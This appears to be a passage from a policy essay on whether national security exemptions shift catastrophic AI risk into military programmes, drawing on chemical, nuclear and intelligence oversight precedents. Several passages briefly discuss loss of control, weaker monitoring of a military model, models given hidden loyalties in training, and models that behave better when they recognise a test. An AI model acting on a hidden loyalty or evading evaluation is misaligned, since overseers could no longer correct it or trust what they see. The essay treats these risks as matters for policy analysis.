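Suppliers have further legal protection when their products are used in combat. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. A federal appeals court dismissed the families' claims in 1992, including those against the companies that built Aegis. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when a contractor has ignored the military's instructions.

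A 1958 law also lets agencies indemnify suppliers against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", except when the supplier's senior managers act in bad faith or cause the harm deliberately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra round of testing costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The testing saves $5 million in expected damages, so it is worthwhile for a supplier that must pay all the damages. If the government has promised to cover 80% of them, the supplier saves only $1 million, less than the testing costs.

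Two things limit the difference between military and civilian suppliers. A catastrophe could cost more than any AI company is worth, so even a fully liable civilian company would pay for only part of the harm. And a developer that sells the same underlying model to the public can still face lawsuits from civilian customers. Liability rules therefore matter most for models or modifications that only the armed forces use.

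### Theft, accidents, loss of control and misuse

Protection against theft is the best argument for a defence programme. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable foreign spies. A defence programme can provide guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff, all of which help prevent theft.

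Intelligence agencies have lost dangerous software despite their secrecy. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. An internal CIA inquiry the same year found that the agency might never have noticed the theft of its own hacking tools if WikiLeaks had not published them. A military copy of a commercial model also gives thieves a second target. A defence programme would therefore reduce the risk of theft only if it held the sole copy or guarded the company's copies too. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That protection does not require moving the models into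 government hands.

Accidents are likely to be worse in military use, because a targeting system that misreads a photograph can kill a family, while the same mistake by a chatbot may embarrass its developer. An enemy can also study the public version of a model to learn how to fool the military one. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, warned that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack the systems built on them.

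The risk of losing control of a model could be lower or higher in a defence programme than in a company. A model on an isolated network has fewer ways to copy itself elsewhere. But CNAS expects the armed forces to be among the first to give models advanced hacking tools, and a model built for cyber operations is most useful when it has access to the internet. CNAS recommends exercises in which testers play the part of a model working against its operators, and buying from at least two developers so that one company's model can check another's. The danger depends more on the model's permissions and monitoring than on whether a company or the military runs it, and outsiders do not know what permissions military models have.

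A defence programme keeps terrorists and ordinary criminals away from a model more reliably than a public website does. The remaining danger comes from people who already have access or who steal it. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, by a former Pentagon cyber official, warns that foreign hackers already use stolen credentials to pass as legitimate users, and that a model trained on military networks could help even a novice get around their security. It recommends that developers adapt a model's safeguards to military work rather than remove them, because removing them would also remove the alarms that could expose a spy. Those alarms would be much less useful if senior officials ordered the misuse, since the warnings would go to people under their command.

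## Will exemptions move catastrophic AI risk toward defence programmes?

The fear that exemptions will push catastrophic AI risk into defence programmes depends on five claims. Civilian safety rules must be burdensome enough that developers want to avoid them. Developers must be able to qualify for the exemption. Governments must want the work and be able to pay for it. Projects must then move into defence programmes, or start there instead of in a company. Finally, the work must be no safer in a defence programme than in a company.

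### What developers would escape

Few companies would hand their research to the military to avoid current laws, because those laws mainly require developers to write and publish documents. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's heaviest duties.

Delay is a bigger worry for them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials pushed to limit the government's early access to new models to 14 days while the White House was drafting its June order on frontier AI. The final order allowed more than twice as long. Although the review is voluntary, they probably cared about its length because a model can lose its lead within months. But joining a defence programme would not avoid the wait, since the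 NSA, a defence agency, already leads the review.

A law that required a licence to train frontier models, or halted their training, would change this calculation if it exempted defence. A company that stayed civilian could lose its next product, and defence work might be the only lawful way to use its billions of dollars' worth of chips for frontier training. Reactor developers have already shown that companies will avoid a civilian licence when the government offers another route.

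The armed forces would probably welcome AI developers too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rival states would honour a voluntary halt to AI development, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", such as autonomous hacking. A halt that bound only companies would leave those militaries free to continue.

Neither kind of law looks close in the United States. In its June order, the White House refused to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". But the administration does sometimes restrict companies, as it did that same month by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models.

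### Moving the training itself

There is no public evidence that any company has moved the training of a frontier model into a defence programme. A developer that did so would have to keep the customers and investors who pay for its training, or a government would have to replace the money the developer lost.

Few governments could afford that. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, or roughly $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than six times as much in 2026. Leicht adds in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that private investors pay for AI because they expect to profit from selling it, and might stop if the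 government took over development.

Staffing would be another obstacle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a large share of the top researchers in an American state project would have to be Chinese nationals, many of whom would struggle to get security clearances.

Working conditions might also slow the research. An American official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build AI agents. This is one anonymous person's estimate about office work. But AI developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so similar restrictions would slow their work considerably.

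The Pentagon doesn't seem to want to train its own models. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, because the leading company changes so often. That is a reason to buy from several developers and leave the expense of competing to them.

Under current law, a company would gain little by training a model under a defence contract and then selling it to civilians, because most of the duties in California and the EU apply once a company releases a model, whoever paid for the training. If the law instead required a licence before training, a company could skip the licence by training under a defence contract and still sell the finished model, unless the law also covered later sales. Reactor developers already have a similar opportunity.

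A government could also force the work to move. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume an American state project would use the same law to obtain chips. If the work moved this way, the safety exemption would have played no part.

### Military versions of commercial models

Companies already make separate versions of their models for the armed forces. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two more had reached the Pentagon's chatbot platform by the end of August. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* names them as Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, an everyday assistant.

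A military version of an AI system adds catastrophic risk if it can give dangerous help that the public version refuses, or take dangerous actions that the public version cannot, and if someone then misuses it, steals it or loses control of it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The news site The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit.

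OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document therefore shows that the Pentagon wanted the phrase, but does not establish whether the signed contract includes it.

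Exemptions did not create the demand for less restricted models. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov before any American state had a frontier safety law in force, and weapons laboratories would need such models under any law. The exemptions could still shield these models from scrutiny, since a company may leave risks from lawful federal use out of its assessment.

A developer can reduce refusals without making a model less safe overall. For example, it could let the model answer questions about explosives while still monitoring it for signs of theft or loss of control. But the monitor on Claude Gov was weaker than the one on the commercial model.

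### Proposals for a state project

The best-known forecast of a state project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would lead the effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and that outright nationalisation was unlikely.

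Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could keep its models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would become the most powerful military weapon. He also thought that somebody with public authority would have to make the hardest safety decisions, such as whether to delay a training run when test results look worrying but a rival may be catching up. He was confident that companies would make these decisions worse than a government would, but not that a government would make them well. None of these reasons concerns escaping civilian safety rules.

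*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes the argument about spying further, saying that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

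"Superintelligence Strategy" was written by Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was running the defence contractor Scale AI when the paper came out. They treat superintelligence as a national security matter but oppose a Manhattan Project to build it, arguing that satellites could easily spot a huge computing site in the desert and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to win. They expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

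*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising but unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. If projects became very hard to sabotage by hacking or other means, rivals could threaten them only with missile attack, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A heavily guarded defence programme would presumably be harder to hack than a company, so it could raise the risk of war even if it lowered the risk of theft.

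A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht replied that people who treat a security takeover of AI as inevitable help to bring it about. Several groups gain from the prediction. If AI became a defence industry, established developers would face fewer new competitors and military suppliers would win contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product willing to make a strategic weapon safer. Other people then rewrite their proposals in security terms to avoid being left out, and the shift speeds up without much debate about whether it is wise.

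Leicht worries the shift would be very hard to reverse, because the Pentagon and its suppliers would come to depend on the money. Officials could also dismiss outside experts by saying those experts lacked classified information.

Some of the evidence Leicht used in March 2025 is out of date. He found little military interest in frontier AI, and since then the Pentagon has put chatbots on its networks and used AI tools in a war. But he has been right so far that development would stay in private companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, though the companies have shown no public sign of merging into a national project.

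Leicht's claim that words matter has some support. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian research institution Takshashila, argues that Anthropic and its rivals strengthened the government's case for controlling AI by spending years comparing it to nuclear weapons. The comparison probably did help, but in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon relied mainly on the simpler argument that a supplier, whether of AI or of trucks, should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

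The nuclear comparison is also misleading about how a government would take over AI development. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are steering AI policy off course. Nuclear weapons and the internet began as government projects, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* points out, while private companies are much more involved in AI. The Manhattan Project did not have to take over a profitable industry with a vast number of customers.

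Some people who want public control of AI do not want a defence programme. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to "oligarchs". The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against public control. A nationalised developer could answer to a civilian ministry, in which case an exemption for defence work might not cover it.

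If the United States starts a defence project, the cause will almost certainly be rivalry with China, whether or not there is an exemption. The states could not regulate a federal laboratory even without an exemption. An exemption would matter more for the kind of partnership Aschenbrenner expects. Its members would still be private companies, and California's exceptions for federal activity and federal contracts would relieve them of some duties.

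Rivalry could also make such a project less careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who fear losing a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI. By contrast, they say, Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Since Compton also worked on a secret wartime weapon, state control does not by itself make people reckless. Much would depend on how close officials thought their rivals were.

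### The danger to the project's own country

An exempt programme could also threaten the country that runs it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. A coup has always needed many soldiers to obey the plotters and many officials to keep the state running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could replace those soldiers and officials would remove that protection.

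Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that openly serve a leader instead of the law, and about hidden loyalties inserted during training. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on if it later helped to build its successors. They also warn that a few people might gain exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Aschenbrenner trusts the state with superintelligence because laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries. Generals offer less protection if machines can do the work of the people they command, which is a serious problem for his case. He can fairly reply that private control could be worse, because a chief executive with the same technology might overthrow the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also take that danger seriously, so they argue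 against concentrated control of any kind.

They recommend that developers train models, including those for military use, to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want independent experts to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems. Officials in an exempt, classified programme could neglect these measures without outsiders noticing. A contract that required a model to refuse as little as possible could even conflict with the first recommendation, unless it made an exception for unlawful orders.

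Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, and the paper is much better evidence of how one could work than of how likely it is. But it shows why hazard per unit could be high even in a defence programme that never had an ordinary accident.

### Safety findings that become secret

Governments can also classify what they learn about a model's dangers while the model stays at a company. Trump's June order already does this to some extent by making the NSA's test of cyber capabilities secret. Such secrecy adds risk if other developers, legislators or the public need the information to prevent harm.

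*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not say who had seen its unpublished testing framework or when companies would use it. The group Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages in September. The pages revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

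The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. A test that was too easy could let a dangerous model through, and a competing developer might repeat an error that the NSA had already found.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a document showing which requests led a model to explain how to build a nuclear weapon would be dangerous. Anthropic has let the US nuclear weapons agency test its models for such knowledge since 2024, and the details remain classified. But a government could usually announce that a model had failed, and roughly how badly, without publishing the test questions.

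This secrecy comes from classification rules that would apply under any safety law, and has little to do with exemptions. It can persist even when the developer has full legal duties, so a legislature could abolish every defence exemption and still leave the public unable to learn what the government knows.

### A licensing law in numbers

In the model of volume and hazard, the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that companies do 100 units of frontier AI work a year and defence programmes do 5, and that each civilian unit has a hazard of 1 point. A legislature then passes a licensing law that halves the hazard of each civilian unit to 0.5 points but exempts defence. Work that moves to defence programmes takes on the hazard of defence work, which the law does not change.

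The table shows how the law would change the total risk, in points.

| Units that move to defence | If defence hazard is 1 per unit | If it is 3 per unit | If it is 5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 10 | −45 | −25 | −5 |
| 20 | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| 40 | −30 | +50 | +130 |

If defence work is only as hazardous as unlicensed civilian work, the law reduces total risk unless every unit moves. If defence work is five times as hazardous, the law increases total risk once 12 units have moved. The result therefore depends mainly on how hazardous defence work is, which is the assumption outsiders are least able to check. They would be more likely to notice that a fifth of the industry had moved.

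The table leaves out shielding, the exemption's effect on work that was already in defence programmes. The five original defence units carry 3 points of risk each, or 15 in total. If the law had covered them and halved their hazard too, total risk would have fallen by another 7.5 points. Each unit that moves to defence adds 2.5 points, so shielding adds more risk than movement until three units have moved. There is no sign that any training has moved so far, which makes shielding the more pressing problem today.

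Each unit of work in a new state project would add 3 points to the total without removing any civilian work, unless the government took the chips and staff from companies.

### Signs that a shift has begun

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments track a few indicators of AI progress and tie them to decisions, so that officials do not start debating only after a change has happened. Governments and outside observers could watch for catastrophic risk moving towards defence programmes in the same way.

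| Sign | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A developer starts calling a training project defence work just as a civilian licensing rule takes effect, with the same site, staff and design | Relabelling |
| A company trains a frontier model on a classified site and later sells it to civilians | Displacement of training |
| A defence budget includes tens of billions of dollars for AI chips, or officials use the Defense Production Act to direct chips to one site | A state project |
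| Military contracts require fewer refusals or weaker monitoring, and no safety report covers the military version | More dangerous variants |
| Companies cut whole categories of danger from their public risk reports on security grounds, or outside evaluators lose access | Safety information becoming secret |

Researchers' behaviour may reveal a large project before any budget does. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. A group of well-known AI researchers who all left their companies and stopped publishing would be just as conspicuous. But AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so silence from one laboratory would be weaker evidence of a secret project than it was in 1942.

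More military contracts or more data centres on military land would be weak evidence of a shift, because companies can have both and still train their models for civilian customers.

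## How can an exemption be written so that safety duties still apply?

Several treaties and laws keep safety duties in force in secret military and intelligence work. Some have lasted for decades, but others stopped working when a government left seats empty or withheld documents.

### Inspecting military chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets armed forces make small amounts of nerve agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, for all permitted purposes. It must declare any site that makes them for protective research. It may make most of them at one small facility, with reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, and up to 10 kilograms a year at one other approved site. International inspectors visit both sites and check the quantities.

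Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a civilian laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for medical or other research does not have to declare it, but a defence laboratory must declare any amount. The treaty is therefore stricter with military work than with civilian work, the reverse of a typical national security exemption. A similar rule for germs would have required the United States to declare Project Jefferson, its plan to make a modified strain of anthrax.

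Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, including an undeclared military base. The host country cannot refuse, but it can use "managed access" to protect its secrets. Its staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random to inspect. If they keep inspectors away from something, they must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

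By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors were much less effective against weapons that governments hid. Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which came months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, suggest that diplomats handled Soviet and South African violations of the biological treaty outside its formal procedures because using them would have meant sharing sensitive intelligence with too many countries. The same worry may have discouraged challenge inspections. The United States also passed a law in 1998 that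 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exemption the chemical treaty does not contain.

### Nuclear inspectors without the power to give orders

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the Energy Department's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It has about 110 staff, keeps inspectors at five of the ten sites, and publishes their weekly observations. The board cannot fine the department or stop its work, but it must publish its formal recommendations, and the Energy Secretary must answer them in writing.

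Experts with security clearances can find some safety faults that outsiders cannot. In January 2024 the board reported that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents with radioactive cargo, such as a vehicle going off a cliff. At a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before they received any radiation. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption.

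The department has sometimes resisted the board. It rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, the department tried in 2018 to restrict the board's access to sites and documents, and Congress responded by limiting the Energy Secretary's power to refuse access.

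Since then the board has nearly run out of members. It has not had its full five members since 2017, and it lost its three-member quorum in January 2025. A second departure that October left only Patricia Lee (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The board can offer only informal advice after a year without a quorum, so it lost the power to make formal recommendations in January 2026.

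The department then also cut off information. In a July letter to Congress, Lee (2026) listed eight refusals in six months and called the access problems the worst in the board's history. Four of them show the kinds of reasons officials gave for refusing.

| What the board asked for | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| To join a regular safety call between weapons sites | The call was only for the weapons agency's staff and contractors |
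| Weekly reports from the Y-12 plant | They contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| To observe planning meetings for plutonium experiments in Nevada | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| Schedules of those experiments | They went beyond the board's mission |

At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, the board could not review the electrical testers that protect the warheads from stray current. The department was increasing weapons production while rewriting its safety rules. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported in November on the restrictions at the Nevada site. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) criticized the White House for still not nominating enough board members.

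Officials may speak more frankly without inspectors present, and some of the documents did cover buildings outside the board's remit. But the board's staff had observed one of the closed series of planning meetings for ten years, and Lee did not cite a lack of security clearance as a reason in the letter. Giving inspectors clearance addresses the concern about secrecy, but officials may still prefer to work unobserved.

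### Overseeing intelligence agencies

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes. In 2014 it concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis and had never made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year.

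This board also has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. A district court ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. Without a quorum, the board cannot open investigations or issue reports of its own, according to Lawfare. Earlier administrations also neglected the board, which was dormant for part of Barack Obama's presidency because it had too few members, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, and lost its quorum again in 2021.

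The board's staff still publish reports. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes one from April that praised Section 702 surveillance and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' messages too rarely. The staff may be right, and a spokesperson said the board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. But critics dismissed the findings because the board had only one member left, so the report could do little to settle the argument.

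Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, is harder to disable than the American oversight board. The Commissioner's office inspects the intelligence agencies, and its judges must approve most of their surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. Removing the Commissioner nearly always requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. If a government left the judges' posts empty, it would soon run short of valid warrants, whereas American agencies face no such constraint when their board has no members.

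The British judges still depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5 admitted to the Commissioner that it had serious problems storing and deleting intercepted data, which some of its officials had known about for years. A tribunal later found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. The judges had meanwhile been approving its warrants on the understanding that it handled the data properly.

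### A negotiated exit for submarine fuel

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency counts and inspects their nuclear material. The treaty bans them from making nuclear weapons but not from using nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a country take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use.

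The country must first tell the agency, promise not to use the material in a weapon, and agree on reporting and, as far as possible, on how long safeguards will be suspended. It must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified details about it.

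No country has used Paragraph 14 yet. Australia may be the first, because under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy American submarines from the early 2030s. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has said that the fuel will arrive in sealed, welded units and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It began negotiating with the agency in 2023 but had not reached an agreement by the end of 2025. China argues that the transfer would violate the treaty and wants all the agency's members involved in the talks.

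The exit covers a known quantity of material, and the country has to negotiate before using it. These are advantages over an exemption that applies automatically to an entire army. However, inspectors might lose track of enough uranium to make several bombs, and this could last about three decades, the life of a submarine's reactor. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine and wants a similar arrangement, so if Australia gets generous terms, it would be hard to refuse other countries the same.

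### Duties that stay with the model

For frontier AI, the equivalent of counting uranium would be recording each military version of a model before it leaves civilian oversight. A developer could register the version with a cleared official, state which model it came from and hand over the test results, without revealing how the armed forces planned to use it. Full civilian duties would resume if anyone later sold it to the public. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike uranium, is easy to copy, so the register could miss some copies.

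A law can attach safety duties to the model and its developer while exempting the military's use. European data protection law already binds telecom companies that serve exempt agencies. The two Senate forum participants who wrote in Just Security proposed something similar for AI, asking for common baseline standards. California could move closer to this by limiting its exclusion for lawful federal activity to harm that a federal body intends. A developer would then have to assess the chance of the Navy losing control of its model, but not the damage the Navy meant to do with it.

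The Pentagon would probably object that a supplier with safety duties might claim a say in military operations. But a duty to test a model and report the results would not let the supplier veto the model's use. The commander would still make that decision, with more information about the model. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer cannot test for conditions it knows nothing about. The agency using the model could describe those conditions in general terms, such as whether the model will have internet access or hacking tools, or it could run the final tests itself.

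This design does not cover a model that a government trains for itself. The American states and the EU lack the power to cover such models, so Congress or a national parliament would have to do it.

### Waivers and equivalent standards

A legislature could require defence bodies to follow the general AI safety law unless a named official signs a waiver for a particular duty and project. America's annual environmental waivers and Britain's exemption certificates already work roughly like this. President Biden's 2024 framework for national security AI also allowed such waivers, and a measure proposed in Congress would require the Pentagon to report the waivers it grants for autonomous weapons.

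An emergency waiver could take effect as soon as the official signs it, with the review to follow, which would address armed forces' objection that paperwork takes time in a war. Routine renewal is a more serious problem than delay. Presidents renewed the Groom Lake waiver year after year. Legislators could require their own approval after the second or third renewal, but time limits can fail. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to end a military operation that Congress has not approved. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

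Alternatively, a law could exempt defence work only if the internal rules for that work protect people as well as the general law does. The British Ministry of Defence already sets itself this standard for workplace safety, and California and the EU use similar comparisons in their AI laws, though not for defence.

An equivalence test leaves room for secrecy and speed, because a defence ministry can meet the standard in its own way, but it is difficult to decide who should judge whether the ministry has met it. The American nuclear weapons agency recently approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex. When the safety board asked for the technical reviews supporting the exemptions, the agency refused because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes", according to Lee. The exemptions may be sound, but the agency is asking everyone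 to accept its judgment.

### Auditors with security clearance

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed outside assessors with security clearances for the classified tests that President Trump's June 2026 order created. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already work on AI and cybersecurity for the government. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their sponsors restrict their outside work. The Federation concedes that an extra reviewer takes time, but the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

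The proposal covers commercial models and leaves the final decision with the agencies. Extending it to the military's own models would create a new conflict of interest. These centres would be independent of the developer, but the Pentagon funds several of them and would also be the customer.

Ashley Deeks suggests a new expert board, perhaps modelled on the privacy board. Patel considers such oversight critical but notes that the privacy board itself would need a much wider mission and more resources to provide it. Since her July 2025 review, the law has become less favourable to such boards. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and that members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their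 protection from dismissal. A board that only inspects and advises might fall outside the ruling, but the court did not define the ruling's limits.

The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit a president's control over such agencies. They make sense for an agency that issues regulations, since they stop a few loyal members from acting alone. For a board of inspectors they can backfire, because a president who dislikes inspections can stop them by leaving seats empty. A better rule would let the remaining members and staff keep inspecting, guarantee their access in law, and suspend the inspected agency's waivers if the board had too few members to review them. Suspending the waivers would copy the British arrangement, in which agencies cannot operate without the judges.

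Congress could also give the work to GAO, its own audit office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. GAO already has staff with security clearances who examine weapons programmes, although intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Because GAO is part of the legislature, it could report a dangerous model but could not order an agency to stop using it.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

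Deeks wants Congress to receive reports on high-risk national security AI, as it does on covert action and risky cyber operations, and would create a joint committee to handle them. Intelligence agencies already brief committees on covert action despite the risk that legislators will leak, which is the usual objection to such reporting. In extraordinary cases, the president can limit the first notice to eight leaders of Congress.

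Patel sees a problem in deciding what Congress needs to hear about military AI systems that run continuously. Limiting the reporting duty to accidents would largely avoid it. A statute could require a report within days whenever a model escapes its operators' control, reaches a network it was not supposed to, contributes to an unintended death or is stolen. The report would come afterwards, so it would not slow an operation.

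Legislators might still ignore the reports. Deeks herself worries that both parties see AI as essential to competition with China and may have little interest in restraining it. Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries, and notes that the government has already released many secret surveillance court opinions with redactions. The summaries would let voters know that accidents were happening, even without the details.

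Reports also depend on someone admitting that an accident happened, so cleared staff need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. The safety board's recent investigation at Pantex began with workers' allegations about the quality of components that keep warheads safe during assembly. The board, an outside body with the clearance to hear the allegations and the expertise to check them, identified 19 ways to improve safety.

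American intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to Congress, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about policy. An agency could describe a warning about a lawful but dangerous model as a difference of that kind. In 2019 the acting intelligence chief initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after government lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern.

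Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with a serious danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. A defence version could use the same test and let staff go directly to cleared committee members. Employees with a safe official channel have less reason to go to a journalist, which may reassure agencies worried about secrecy.

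### Hazards beyond the reach of these designs

All of these designs fail when work is undeclared, because auditors cannot inspect a project they do not know about. Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria missed undeclared work, and a small AI programme on existing government computers would be easier to hide than a nerve agent factory. Whistleblowers are probably the best chance of discovering such a programme.

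Cleared auditors would also miss dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so an honest reviewer with full access could still approve a model that later acts against its operators. The benefit of better access would therefore be limited by how quickly testing methods improve.

A national law cannot make a rival country careful, and it may not reassure that country's generals, who could mistake a well-inspected defensive programme for preparation to attack. Safety duties also would not prevent a catastrophe that a government chose to risk. If a president lawfully ordered the armed forces to give a model some control over nuclear weapons, auditors could warn against it and committees could object, but the order would stand unless a statute prohibited it. Deeks's proposed law would include such a prohibition.
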